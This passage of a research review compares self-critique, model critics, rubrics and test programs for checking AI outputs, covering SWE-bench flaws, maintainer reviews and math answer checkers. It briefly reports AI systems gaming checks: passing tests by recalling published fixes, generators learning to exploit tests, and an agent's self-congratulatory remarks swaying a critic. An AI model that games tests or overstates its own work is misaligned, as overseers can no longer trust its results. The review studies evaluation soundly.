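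The checklist scores agreed less with human preferences than Skywork's. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with preference labels, the checklist chose the preferred answer in 80.7% of difficult chat pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 89.9% and 93.0% for Skywork. Yet training on Skywork's scores made the model worse at FollowBench. Agreement with people, including experts, is therefore not enough to show that a rubric will work as a reward. Training depends on whether the critic can distinguish between the answers the generator produces, which may differ in ways that the labelled pairs do not.

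Rubrics can also guide a single revision without training, but the evidence for this is less encouraging. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, tested this with two Qwen generators on six benchmarks covering stories, other writing, conversation and general requests. A critic suggested one revision, then chose between the revision and the draft. Another language model compared the chosen version with a direct answer from the same generator, so a 50% win rate would mean no benefit.

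The result was 48.0% for the smaller generator and 46.9% for the larger with a general critic, and 48.7% and 48.1% with a rubric written for each task. The rubric method came from work on training rewards, and this adaptation left out the training, so the result doesn't count against the method's original use. But it contrasts sharply with the gains in *Self-Refine*. Newer models' first drafts may have fewer obvious faults to repair, which gives a mediocre critic more opportunities to make a good answer worse.

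### Moving requirements from the critic to code

Some questions in a rubric have exact answers. It makes sense to have a program answer these, because language models can be poor at counting letters or words. In the checklist method, a language model decides which questions to give to a program. It is instructed to write a program only if it is certain that the program will check the requirement exactly, and to decline about 95% of the time. For example, a program can check whether a text contains any Arabic by looking for Arabic characters, but it can't check exactly whether a course outline includes two mid-term exams, because there are many ways to describe them.

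If there is a program, its verdict counts as 0 or 100, and the system averages it with the critic's score for that question. For the model in the table above, accuracy on FollowBench was 73.6% with programs alone, 73.8% with the critic alone and 75.3% with both. But for a version of Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, adding programs lowered the result from 55.3% to 51.7%.

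One of the published examples shows how a program can mislead. A garbled reply to the Spanish translation request mixed a few Spanish words with fragments of other languages, including Chinese characters. The program that checked whether the text was in Spanish gave it 100 and the critic gave it 0, so the reply averaged 50 on a question it should have failed. The model had evidently written an approximate test despite its instructions, perhaps because telling whether a text is Spanish seems more mechanical than it is.

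#### Learning checks from examples

People who can't state a rule can often label examples. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from a set of outputs marked acceptable or unacceptable and searches for a few short Python functions that reproduce the labels. A language model proposes several sets of functions. The system runs them and collects the bad outputs they accept and the good ones they reject. A critic, which judges the functions rather than the outputs, explains these mistakes, and the model edits the functions. The search repeats this 20 times, favouring sets that match the labels, contain few functions and have not yet been explored much.

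The final sets had between one and six functions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them by F1, which combines the share of acceptable outputs a check accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. When GPT-5.4 did the search, F1 rose from 30.1 to 85.1 on a benchmark of multi-step software calls and from 28.5 to 42.6 on one of precise writing instructions. Giving the best functions to GPT-4.1 as tools raised its success rate on the writing instructions from 34.7% to 51.7%.

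These F1 scores come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the functions would do on new outputs. The set of functions that had scored 85.1 scored only 49.7 on another model's outputs for the same problems, no better than the set the search began with. Other sets transferred well. For example, on the writing instructions, the functions that Gemini 3.1 Pro found scored 81.5 on the outputs used in the search and 79.5 on the other model's outputs.

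Some of the failures come from the functions themselves. One function fails any program whose text contains "probably" or "maybe". These words may predict errors in GPT-4.1's code, since a model may write such comments when it is stuck, but they do not make the code wrong, and a generator could pass by deleting the comment. A set of functions for competition mathematics requires the answer to match a reference answer, which nobody has for a new problem.

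The functions are also less independent of language models than they look, because a model first reads the output and extracts the fields they test, such as the final answer or the list of steps. If the model extracts the wrong answer, the program will check that wrong answer the same way each time.

#### Repairing code with tests

Other experts can't program, but they can describe a rule in words and recognise violations. *Automating Thought of Search*, by Cao, Katz and colleagues, lets such experts contribute examples. A language model writes two functions for a puzzle, one that lists the legal next moves and one that recognises a solution. An ordinary search program then uses them to solve every puzzle of that type. Tests run the functions on known cases, and each failure goes back to the model with a request to explain and fix it.

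In the Game of 24, one test checks that the list [24, 1] does not count as solved, because a number is left over. Another checks that each move shortens the list by one. Anyone who knows the game can easily write these tests. In Blocksworld, the first functions Llama 3.1 405B wrote solved no problems. After feedback from the tests, its revised functions solved 86% on average, with about three calls to the model.

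Functions could pass the tests and still be unsound. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that treated any square without a wall as empty, even if it held a box. The code passed every test but solved none of the problems correctly, although the instructions had explained what an empty square was. An additional test checking that no two objects occupy the same place would have caught the mistake. In runs that included this test and passed all the others, accuracy averaged 82%. Cao and colleagues therefore still validated every solution separately.

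Their tests resemble the way the Yamanashi hospital used head nurses' objections to refine its rota program. Both methods turn an expert's reactions into rules, one case at a time, and miss anything that did not come up in those cases.

### Choosing a critic by its weakest point

Some standards are hard to express in code even with good examples. Xu and colleagues still use a critic for these, but they test it before relying on it. A language model proposes several scoring programs. They call these programs verifiers, but each one contains criteria that a critic scores and a formula for combining the scores. The system also collects ordinary answers and makes a copy of each with one property broken, for example by removing required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. A useful scoring program should give the original a higher score than the copy.

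The system compares scoring programs by their accuracy on the kind of damage each handles worst, and chooses the one with the highest such accuracy. Suppose one program recognises the better answer 95%, 95% and 55% of the time for three kinds of damage, and another does so 80%, 80% and 75% of the time. The first has the higher average, but the system chooses the second because nobody knows in advance which faults will be common in real drafts. If all of them were of the third kind, the first program would be right only 55% of the time.

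For each new request, the critic then identifies the criterion on which the draft is weakest, and the generator makes one repair. The system returns the repaired version only if it scores higher by a set margin. It also turns accepted repairs into short advice for later tasks. At intervals, it proposes new scoring programs based on recurring faults. A new program replaces the old one only if it does better on its worst kind of damage, wins more of a separate set of comparisons than it loses, and does at most slightly worse on any kind of damage.

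On the six open-ended benchmarks, the judge preferred the result to a direct answer 59.0% of the time for the smaller generator and 57.2% for the larger, where the general critic had fallen below 50%. Most of the gain came from repairing the current draft. On Arena-Hard, the smaller generator scored 58.3% with the full system and 50.8% when the system stored advice but made no repairs. Choosing the first scoring program at random, never updating it, or storing no advice each lowered the score by less than two points.

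Only a model judged these outputs, and it was not fully independent. For the larger generator, the system derived some of its criteria by comparing the generator's answers with those of a stronger model, which was also the final judge. That model may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. This can't explain the whole effect, because the smaller generator gained more and its criteria came from a comparison with a different model. But all the models belonged to the Qwen family and may share preferences.

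Xu and colleagues also show that a better critic sometimes changes little, because its choice affects whether the final output is adequate only when exactly one of the draft and the revision is adequate. If that happens in 20% of cases, a critic that picks the adequate one 80% of the time instead of 60% raises the share of adequate final outputs by only 4 percentage points.

### Dividing the rota

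The ward manager could divide the checks on the rota and its note as follows.

| Requirement | Check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody works two nights in a row | Program | A shift last Sunday, unless it has last week's rota |
| Every night has a nurse | Program | A nurse who is on leave, unless it has the leave list |
| The nights are shared fairly | Program, once the manager has chosen a definition | Needs that the definition ignores |
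| The note mentions all four nurses | Program | What it says about them |
| The note gives no private reasons for anyone's shifts | Critic | Whether the person minds |
| The note treats everyone's free time as equally valuable | Critic | An assumption it shares with the generator |

The last two rows replace "is the note considerate?" with questions that point to particular sentences. They do not cover everything that makes a note considerate, but they would give the critic a reason to recheck the remarks about Dev's children and Ben's lack of a family.

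The manager could test the critic by the same method as Xu and colleagues. The manager would take old notes that caused no complaints, add one private detail to some copies and one slighting comparison to others, and count how often the critic preferred the original. If it caught 19 of 20 private details but only 11 of 20 slights, its average would be 75% even though it was close to guessing about slights. Seeing the two results separately, the manager would know to read the notes for slights personally.

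### When self-critique helps

Self-critique is most promising when a flaw is easy to recognise once pointed out and the standard can be put into words. A model may overlook privacy while writing a note to explain a rota, yet answer correctly when asked whether the note reveals anyone's family circumstances. Bai and colleagues' principles worked in a similar way, by directing the model's attention to harm after it had focused on being helpful. The critique has to raise a question that the generator had not addressed, but it doesn't have to contain new information.

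A critic cannot supply facts that neither it nor the generator has. Dev may have already told the whole ward about his children, in which case the remark is harmless, or he may have told only the manager. The critic can't find out which by rereading the request, but it could notice that the answer matters and ask. If it guesses instead, the revision may remove something true and welcome or leave in something hurtful. The same applies to advice that depends on a person's health or finances, and to a summary if the critic does not have the original text.

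When people disagree about a standard, a critic can apply a principle but has no authority to choose it. If one nurse thinks night shifts should be split equally and another thinks parents need more flexibility, a critic told to be fair will settle on one view or mix the two, perhaps differently on each run. Writing the principle down makes the choice visible and the verdicts more consistent, but the manager still has to answer to the nurses who disagree with it.

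The blind spots a critic shares with the generator are the hardest to detect from its critiques. If a model has learned from many texts that people without children are the natural choice for weekend shifts, it may write the sentence about Ben and then find nothing wrong with it. Asking the same model for more critiques is unlikely to help, and even models from different families can make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine judges showed. A specific question about whose time is valued in the note may overcome the problem, but someone, probably Ben in this case, has to think of that question first.

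## Code: unit tests, model critics and human reviewers

Code is easier to check than a covering note but harder than a plan. Running it shows what it does, but tests try only some inputs and check only what somebody thought to test. A model critic can judge the same code by reading it, so researchers can compare the two checks directly, using further tests or a human reviewer as the ground truth.

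### How tests judge a patch

Much of this research uses SWE-bench, a collection of problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, a user's report of a fault or request for a change. A coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in steps) receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

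One issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library. The function should find every *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *a* was 289, *n* was 5 and *p* was 17, it left out the solution *x* = 0. This is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, so 0⁵ and 289 both leave remainder 0. A test can run the repaired function on these numbers and check that 0 is in the result.

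Each problem has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Regression tests, the second set, pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch if it hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent doesn't see the tests, and its patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many faulty problems. Some tests were flaky, meaning their results could change even when the code had not, for example because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

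### Correct patches that fail

Even the reviewed tests reject some good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests before they check anything.

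In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, the original fix for the `nthroot_mod` problem dealt with three issues and the tests check all three, but the agent receives only the one about the missing zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The audit selected problems that o3 often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it found 82 flawed problems, which means that by its count at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated only 5% to 10%.

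A pass can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the information given. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter as part of a later version of the software. Models are trained on public code, including the published fixes for these problems, so a model can pass by reproducing a detail from its training data that a competent programmer could not have guessed. For both reasons, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

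OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which leaves 19.7% of tasks failed. By the lower count, 27.4% of tasks are broken, so at least 7.7% of all tasks must be broken and still passed.

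Some of these passes may come from tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review in 4.1%. The agents may have missed it more often because a weak test produces no error message to investigate. Larger test suites for HumanEval had revealed the same fault years earlier, for example in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, where the solution passed only because no test contained a decimal.

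### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

Before a real project accepts a patch that passes the tests, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) reads it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgements with test results. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

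The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, disagreeing with the original reviewers on the rest. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have met the maintainers' standard. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and judged them leniently, in which case the adjustment is too small and the true gap is narrower than 24 points.

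Some of the rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. But the maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or did not fix the issue, and the two sets of tests are meant to catch exactly those faults. Objections to final details explain little of the gap, which hardly changed when METR also counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

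Test scores can also rise without a matching rise in the share of patches that maintainers accept. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted barely more of its patches because many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly in code quality.

These models had one attempt and could not respond to a review, whereas human programmers usually revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better anyway. An earlier METR comparison is of limited use here because it covered only 18 tasks and one model, used METR's own staff as reviewers, and had human patches averaging more than 500 lines, compared with 17 in the later study.

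The maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This rate is much lower than in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

### How a critic judges the same patch

A critic can read the patch alone or the whole record of the agent's work, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, their results and its own remarks. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to read the record and answer YES or NO to whether the agent had solved the problem. The score is the model's probability of answering YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. For example, if the probability of YES is 0.6 and the probability of NO is 0.2, the score is 0.75.

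The record contains evidence, such as the result of a test that the agent ran, but also the agent's opinion of its own work. When the critic had to choose among 26 attempts at each problem, it found a correct patch for 42.8% of problems with the full record and 37.6% with the patch alone. That drop doesn't show whether the critic lost useful evidence or only persuasive remarks. An incorrect patch that it accepted suggests that the remarks matter. The critic gave most attention to the agent's exclamation that the fix worked and to a list of its supposed achievements, including "Ensured edge cases are handled". Attention inside a model is only weak evidence of what caused its verdict, but later researchers hid the record from their critics because of the risk that such remarks would sway them.

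A critic can also explain its verdict. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, began with Qwen3-30B, which accepted almost every run, including all but 51 of 14,704 failed ones. They trained it on explanations that GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing a successful and a failed run on the same issue. They then trained it on over 100,000 other runs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the test result.

The critic's accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. Because 66% of the evaluation runs succeeded, a critic that accepted every run would have matched the first-stage score. The final critic accepted 85% of the successful runs and 36% of the failed ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by only about 2.4. Hu and Chong have not yet tested whether the critic's explanations are correct or whether it can choose a good patch from several.

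Both critics learned from labels produced by tests. If a test wrongly rejects patches that don't contain a function called `get_annotation`, a critic trained on its results may learn to reject them too. Such a critic can generalise to projects without tests, but its training gives it no evidence about what maintainers want beyond the test results.

### Choosing among several attempts

Early work showed how much an agent could gain from resampling if a correct attempt were always selected when one existed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek model make up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% if any of the 250 counted. They used the same tests to select a patch and to grade it. For competition mathematics, where no such tests were available, a Llama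 model with 10,000 attempts produced at least one correct answer to 98.4% of problems, but majority voting or a scoring model selected the correct answer for no more than 41.4%.

A programmer fixing a new issue doesn't have the hidden tests either and needs another way to choose among patches. Researchers have tried tests that a model writes from the issue and critics that read the patches. All of the following experiments used the hidden tests as the ground truth.

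Jain and colleagues trained an agent to write ten tests for each issue. Their system first discarded patches that did worse than others on the project's existing regression tests, then chose the patch that passed most of the new ones. With 26 attempts per problem, the system solved 43.7% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as their critic's 42.8%.

The tests failed for different reasons than the critic did. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests gave different results for the best correct and incorrect patches, so many patches tied. Many tests passed on the original faulty code, so they had not reproduced the fault, and others had bugs that made even a correct patch fail. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

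In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger critic to choose among 32 attempts. With a limit of 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), the critic could score only 12.5% of the records from one generator, and the attempts it chose solved 67.4% of problems. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens let it score all of them and increased the share of problems solved to 74.4%. With too little training data, the critic's selections could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because each extra attempt might be an unfamiliar wrong patch that it scored highly.

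*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric instead of a trained critic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote criteria for whether the changes were small and in the right place, and whether the patch did what the issue asked, avoided tricks such as weakening the tests, and would run properly. GPT-5 then read each patch, without the agent's record, and marked each criterion as met or not. The score was the weighted share of criteria met. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also explored the project and wrote tests.

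| Experiment and generator | Attempts per problem | One attempt | Chosen by model-written tests | Chosen by critic | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, their own 32B agent | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% | not given |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | not given |
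| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% |

The test figures for Shum and colleagues come from the better of two test-based methods. With Qwen3-Coder-Max, the other method scored 65.0%, which was worse than submitting a single attempt.

In the two later studies, the critics scored 5 to 8 points higher than tests that models wrote from an issue. This result does not cover the tests of a well-maintained project, which may contain years of its maintainers' knowledge. Hidden tests, which are also programs, decided every score, and Shum and colleagues' critic had the advantage of learning from similar tests. The rubric had no such training. Since the same model wrote both the rubrics and the tests, the comparison suggests that stating what a good patch should do is easier than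 writing a working test for it. The rubrics did get some extra help from GPT-5, which judged the patches. Without a rubric, GPT-5 reached 37.1% and 50.2%, which was also better than the tests.

### Using the critic's uncertainty

Critics that give whole-number scores often can't separate two attempts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, an ordinary critic gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, reduce these ties by using information that the critic already produces. (Their "verifier" is a critic by the definitions used here.)

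Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it might write. An ordinary critic reports only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues use the expected score, which is the average of all the scores weighted by their probabilities. This can distinguish two attempts that an ordinary critic would both score as 5. If the critic gives the first attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, its expected score is 4.6. If it gives the second a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, its expected score is 4.9.

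The full formula also averages over *C* criteria and *K* repeated evaluations:

*R* = (1/*CK*) ΣΣΣ *pᵢvᵢ*

Here *vᵢ* is a possible score and *pᵢ* is its probability. The three sums run over the criteria, the repetitions and the possible scores.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often the critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one at the same task. This rate rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scale to 77.5% with 20 possible scores. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. When the critic judged the requirements, the final output and signs of error as separate criteria, the rate was about 76% for each criterion and 78.3% for all three combined. A single evaluation with expected scores was about as accurate as 16 evaluations by the ordinary critic.

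In one example, two agents tried to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the old query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other agent never checked its query against the real database. Gemini usually noticed the difference but described it as minor. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the ordinary critic preferred the right attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores, the critic was right 69 times and wrong 31 times, and with a 20-point scale it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have made the ordinary critic right about 56 times, so the probabilities did contain useful information. However, they also turned some harmless ties into mistakes.

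Choosing among five attempts by expected score modestly raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.5 completed, from 83.1% with a single attempt to 86.5%. Kwok and colleagues also report that perfect selection would reach 98.9%, but that figure assumes choosing from the attempts of every system on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Perfect selection among the same five attempts would have reached 92.1%. Of the 12.4 points between 86.5% and 98.9%, then, 5.6 are due to the critic's mistakes and 6.8 to tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in all five attempts.

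On SWE-bench Verified, the critic chose from three attempts, each by a different model, and reached 78.2%. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone. The 1.4-point gain over that model required two more attempts and the critic's comparisons.

### A good selector can be a bad teacher

To select the best of several patches, a critic only has to rank a good one first. When its scores are used as rewards in training, the rest of the ranking and the size of each score also matter. Shum and colleagues found two critics that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with the first but became unstable and collapsed with the second.

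The second critic was worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones across the whole range. Its calibration error, the gap between its scores and the true chance of success, was also about three times as large. If patches it scores at 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, the generator receives far too much reward for them.

For their main experiment, Shum and colleagues added their better critic's score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests. A patch that passed the tests received 1 plus the critic's score, a finished patch that failed received the critic's score alone, and an unfinished attempt received the score minus 0.5. No failing patch can therefore earn more than a passing one, but the critic's score still ranks patches with the same test result, so the generator can learn from a problem even when every attempt fails.

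The trained model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. On Terminal-Bench, the model scored 32.5% with the combined reward, 30.0% with tests alone, 31.3% with the good critic alone and 15.0% with a poorly calibrated critic alone. Training with the critic alone produced faster progress at first but fell behind later, probably because nothing corrected the critic's mistakes. Generators can also learn to exploit the tests, so the choice of reward is a bigger problem than these scores suggest.

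### Checking work in web services

Agents also do office work, such as assigning tasks to colleagues or sorting files, in web services where no programmer has written tests. A model can write a checking program for each kind of task, or a critic can inspect each result separately. Ning and colleagues compared the two methods, giving both the same model, DeepSeek Flash, and the same access to the services.

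One comparison introduced faults into successful results that involved collections of items, such as leaving out a file from a set. The programs accepted 3.5% of the faulty results, and the critic accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of the correct results, while the critic accepted 98.6%. A program applies a definition of success fixed in advance, so it can reject a valid alternative that its author had not considered. The critic can recognise such an alternative but may not count every file.

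The critic did better overall than the programs on results that agents had produced in ordinary use. The average of the share of correct results accepted and the share of wrong results rejected was 99.0% for the critic and 92.1% for the programs. The critic's high error rate on planted faults is therefore a poor guide to how often it errs in routine work, but those errors show a kind of mistake to expect.

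A program took 0.58 seconds to check a result, while the critic took about 21 seconds. Writing the program also takes time, so it typically became faster overall after about 12 uses.

Ning and colleagues then used these checks to decide when an agent should stop. In 44 cases they interrupted an agent partway through its task. If the check rejected the result, the agent received a message that reported the rejection without giving the reason and asked it to continue. The final result was correct in 33 cases with the programs and 41 with the critic. It was correct in 42 when the agent was instead asked twice, with no check, to finish the job and preserve completed work. False rejections caused some of the failures. In one case, the program rejected a task that the agent had correctly assigned to the current backend team. The agent then moved two tasks to the old team, and the program accepted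 the result.

### Reviews for programmers

A critic that comments on code for a human programmer has to find faults worth the programmer's time, but it doesn't need to decide whether to accept the code. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, was an early model for writing such comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. Most early model reviewers saw only the changed lines. OpenAI's newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code, and with that access GPT-5 found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms.

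Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some faults in order to reduce false alarms, since programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They estimate the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment about a serious bug takes 10 minutes to check, would save 60 minutes if correct, and would cause another 20 minutes of confusion if wrong. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. A style comment that also takes 10 minutes to check but would save only 5 is not worth making, even if it is certainly correct.

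Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a useful measure of whether people find the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment about something trivial or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer. It also doesn't account for faults the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that accepted code now needs fewer bug fixes later, but they give no figures and warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

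The reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing agent, Codex, use the same underlying model. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's code and 53% of its comments on human code. In a separate test on faults that people had already confirmed, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than in human code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. Shared blind spots could explain the gaps, but so could differences between the tasks that Codex and human programmers work on, or subtler remaining faults in Codex's code. The reviewer also runs the code, which gives it evidence from outside the model, so it should do better than a model that only rereads its own work.

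### Running both

If tests and critics make different mistakes, using both should help more than improving either one. Jain and colleagues tested this with the two checks that had each reached about 43% on SWE-bench Verified. Their combined system kept only the patches with the highest critic scores, then added the number of tests each patch had passed to its critic score. The critic score lies between 0 and 1, so in this sum it only breaks ties between patches that passed the same number of tests.

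The combination solved 51.0% of problems. Compared with a single attempt, tests alone added 9.3 points, the critic alone added 8.4, and the two together added 16.6, almost the sum. This suggests that the checks found largely different faults. The critic separated patches that had tied on the tests, and the tests exposed patches whose descriptions sounded better than their code. Without the first step, which removes patches with poor critic scores, the combination solved 49.8%, probably because a misleading test could then raise the ranking of a patch that the critic had scored poorly.

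Even existing tests were valuable. With the project's regression tests and no new ones, the critic solved 47.4%. Adding more tests could also be a better use of computing time than adding more attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 21 raised the combined system from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 attempts and running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. Writing tests also usually took less computing time than writing patches.

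A critic can find faults that tests miss, mostly ones that leave the tested behaviour unchanged. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored poorly against the researchers' rubrics. In a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric-based objections as useful. Many of them concerned patches that treated a symptom without fixing its cause, or that missed an unusual case. GPT-5 had also graded the patches against the rubrics, so its rating is not independent, but METR's maintainers rejected passing patches for similar reasons.

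The other 46% of objections were redundant, mistaken or too specific. Some rubrics required a change in a particular place when the human programmers had fixed the issue correctly somewhere else. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` has the same fault, but a programmer can recognise it more easily in a rubric, which states the requirement in plain words, than in a test that fails with an import error. Still, a project that automatically rejected every patch with a low rubric score would discard some correct patches that had passed its tests.

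## How often critics and checking programs are wrong

To measure how often a check is wrong, researchers run it on a fixed set of outputs and compare its verdicts with ground truth. They can get the ground truth by building outputs known to be correct or incorrect, by paying experts to label real outputs, or by having other models label them, and each method leaves different errors unmeasured.

### Programs that compare an answer with a key

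Many mathematics problems have a short final answer. A program can find that answer in the model's output, clean up its formatting and compare it with an answer key. The comparison can be difficult because the same answer can be written in many ways.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four configurations of widely used answer checkers without labelling any outputs. Xin took 4,990 answers from answer keys and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Every rewrite is still correct, so any rejection is the checker's mistake. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts and scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The table below refers to LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics.

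| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Three stages: exact text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | No verdict returned (all) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

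The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a model's benchmark score can depend on a setting that papers rarely report. Most of these faults would be easy to fix. The figures overstate the problem in practice, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Without the 2,000 synthetic answers, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%, and the text normaliser dropped to second place.

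The three-stage checker never rejected a correct rewrite that it could parse, but it accepted some wrong numbers. It allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. When Xin added or subtracted one, the checker accepted every wrong answer if the key was 10,000 or more and none if the key was smaller. The false positive rate averaged 16%, but it would have been zero in an audit that used only small numbers.

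In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and kept 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a common checker, had rejected. Two other language models then compared each answer with the key, and agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

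In *TinyV*, 38% of the responses the checker rejected were correct, though the abstract describes this figure as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million answers. If nearly all the answers the checker accepted were correct, its false negative rate was roughly 10%.

### Critics on the same kind of problem

Gupta and Joshi report a similar figure from a study that tested both kinds of check on MATH-500. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model critic rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula for accepted outputs, 96% of the answers this critic accepts are correct if the generator solves 90% of the problems, but only 52% are correct if it solves 30%.

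Critics can also be too strict. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, rejected 39.2% of correct solutions and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong solutions were artificial, which may have made them easier to recognise.

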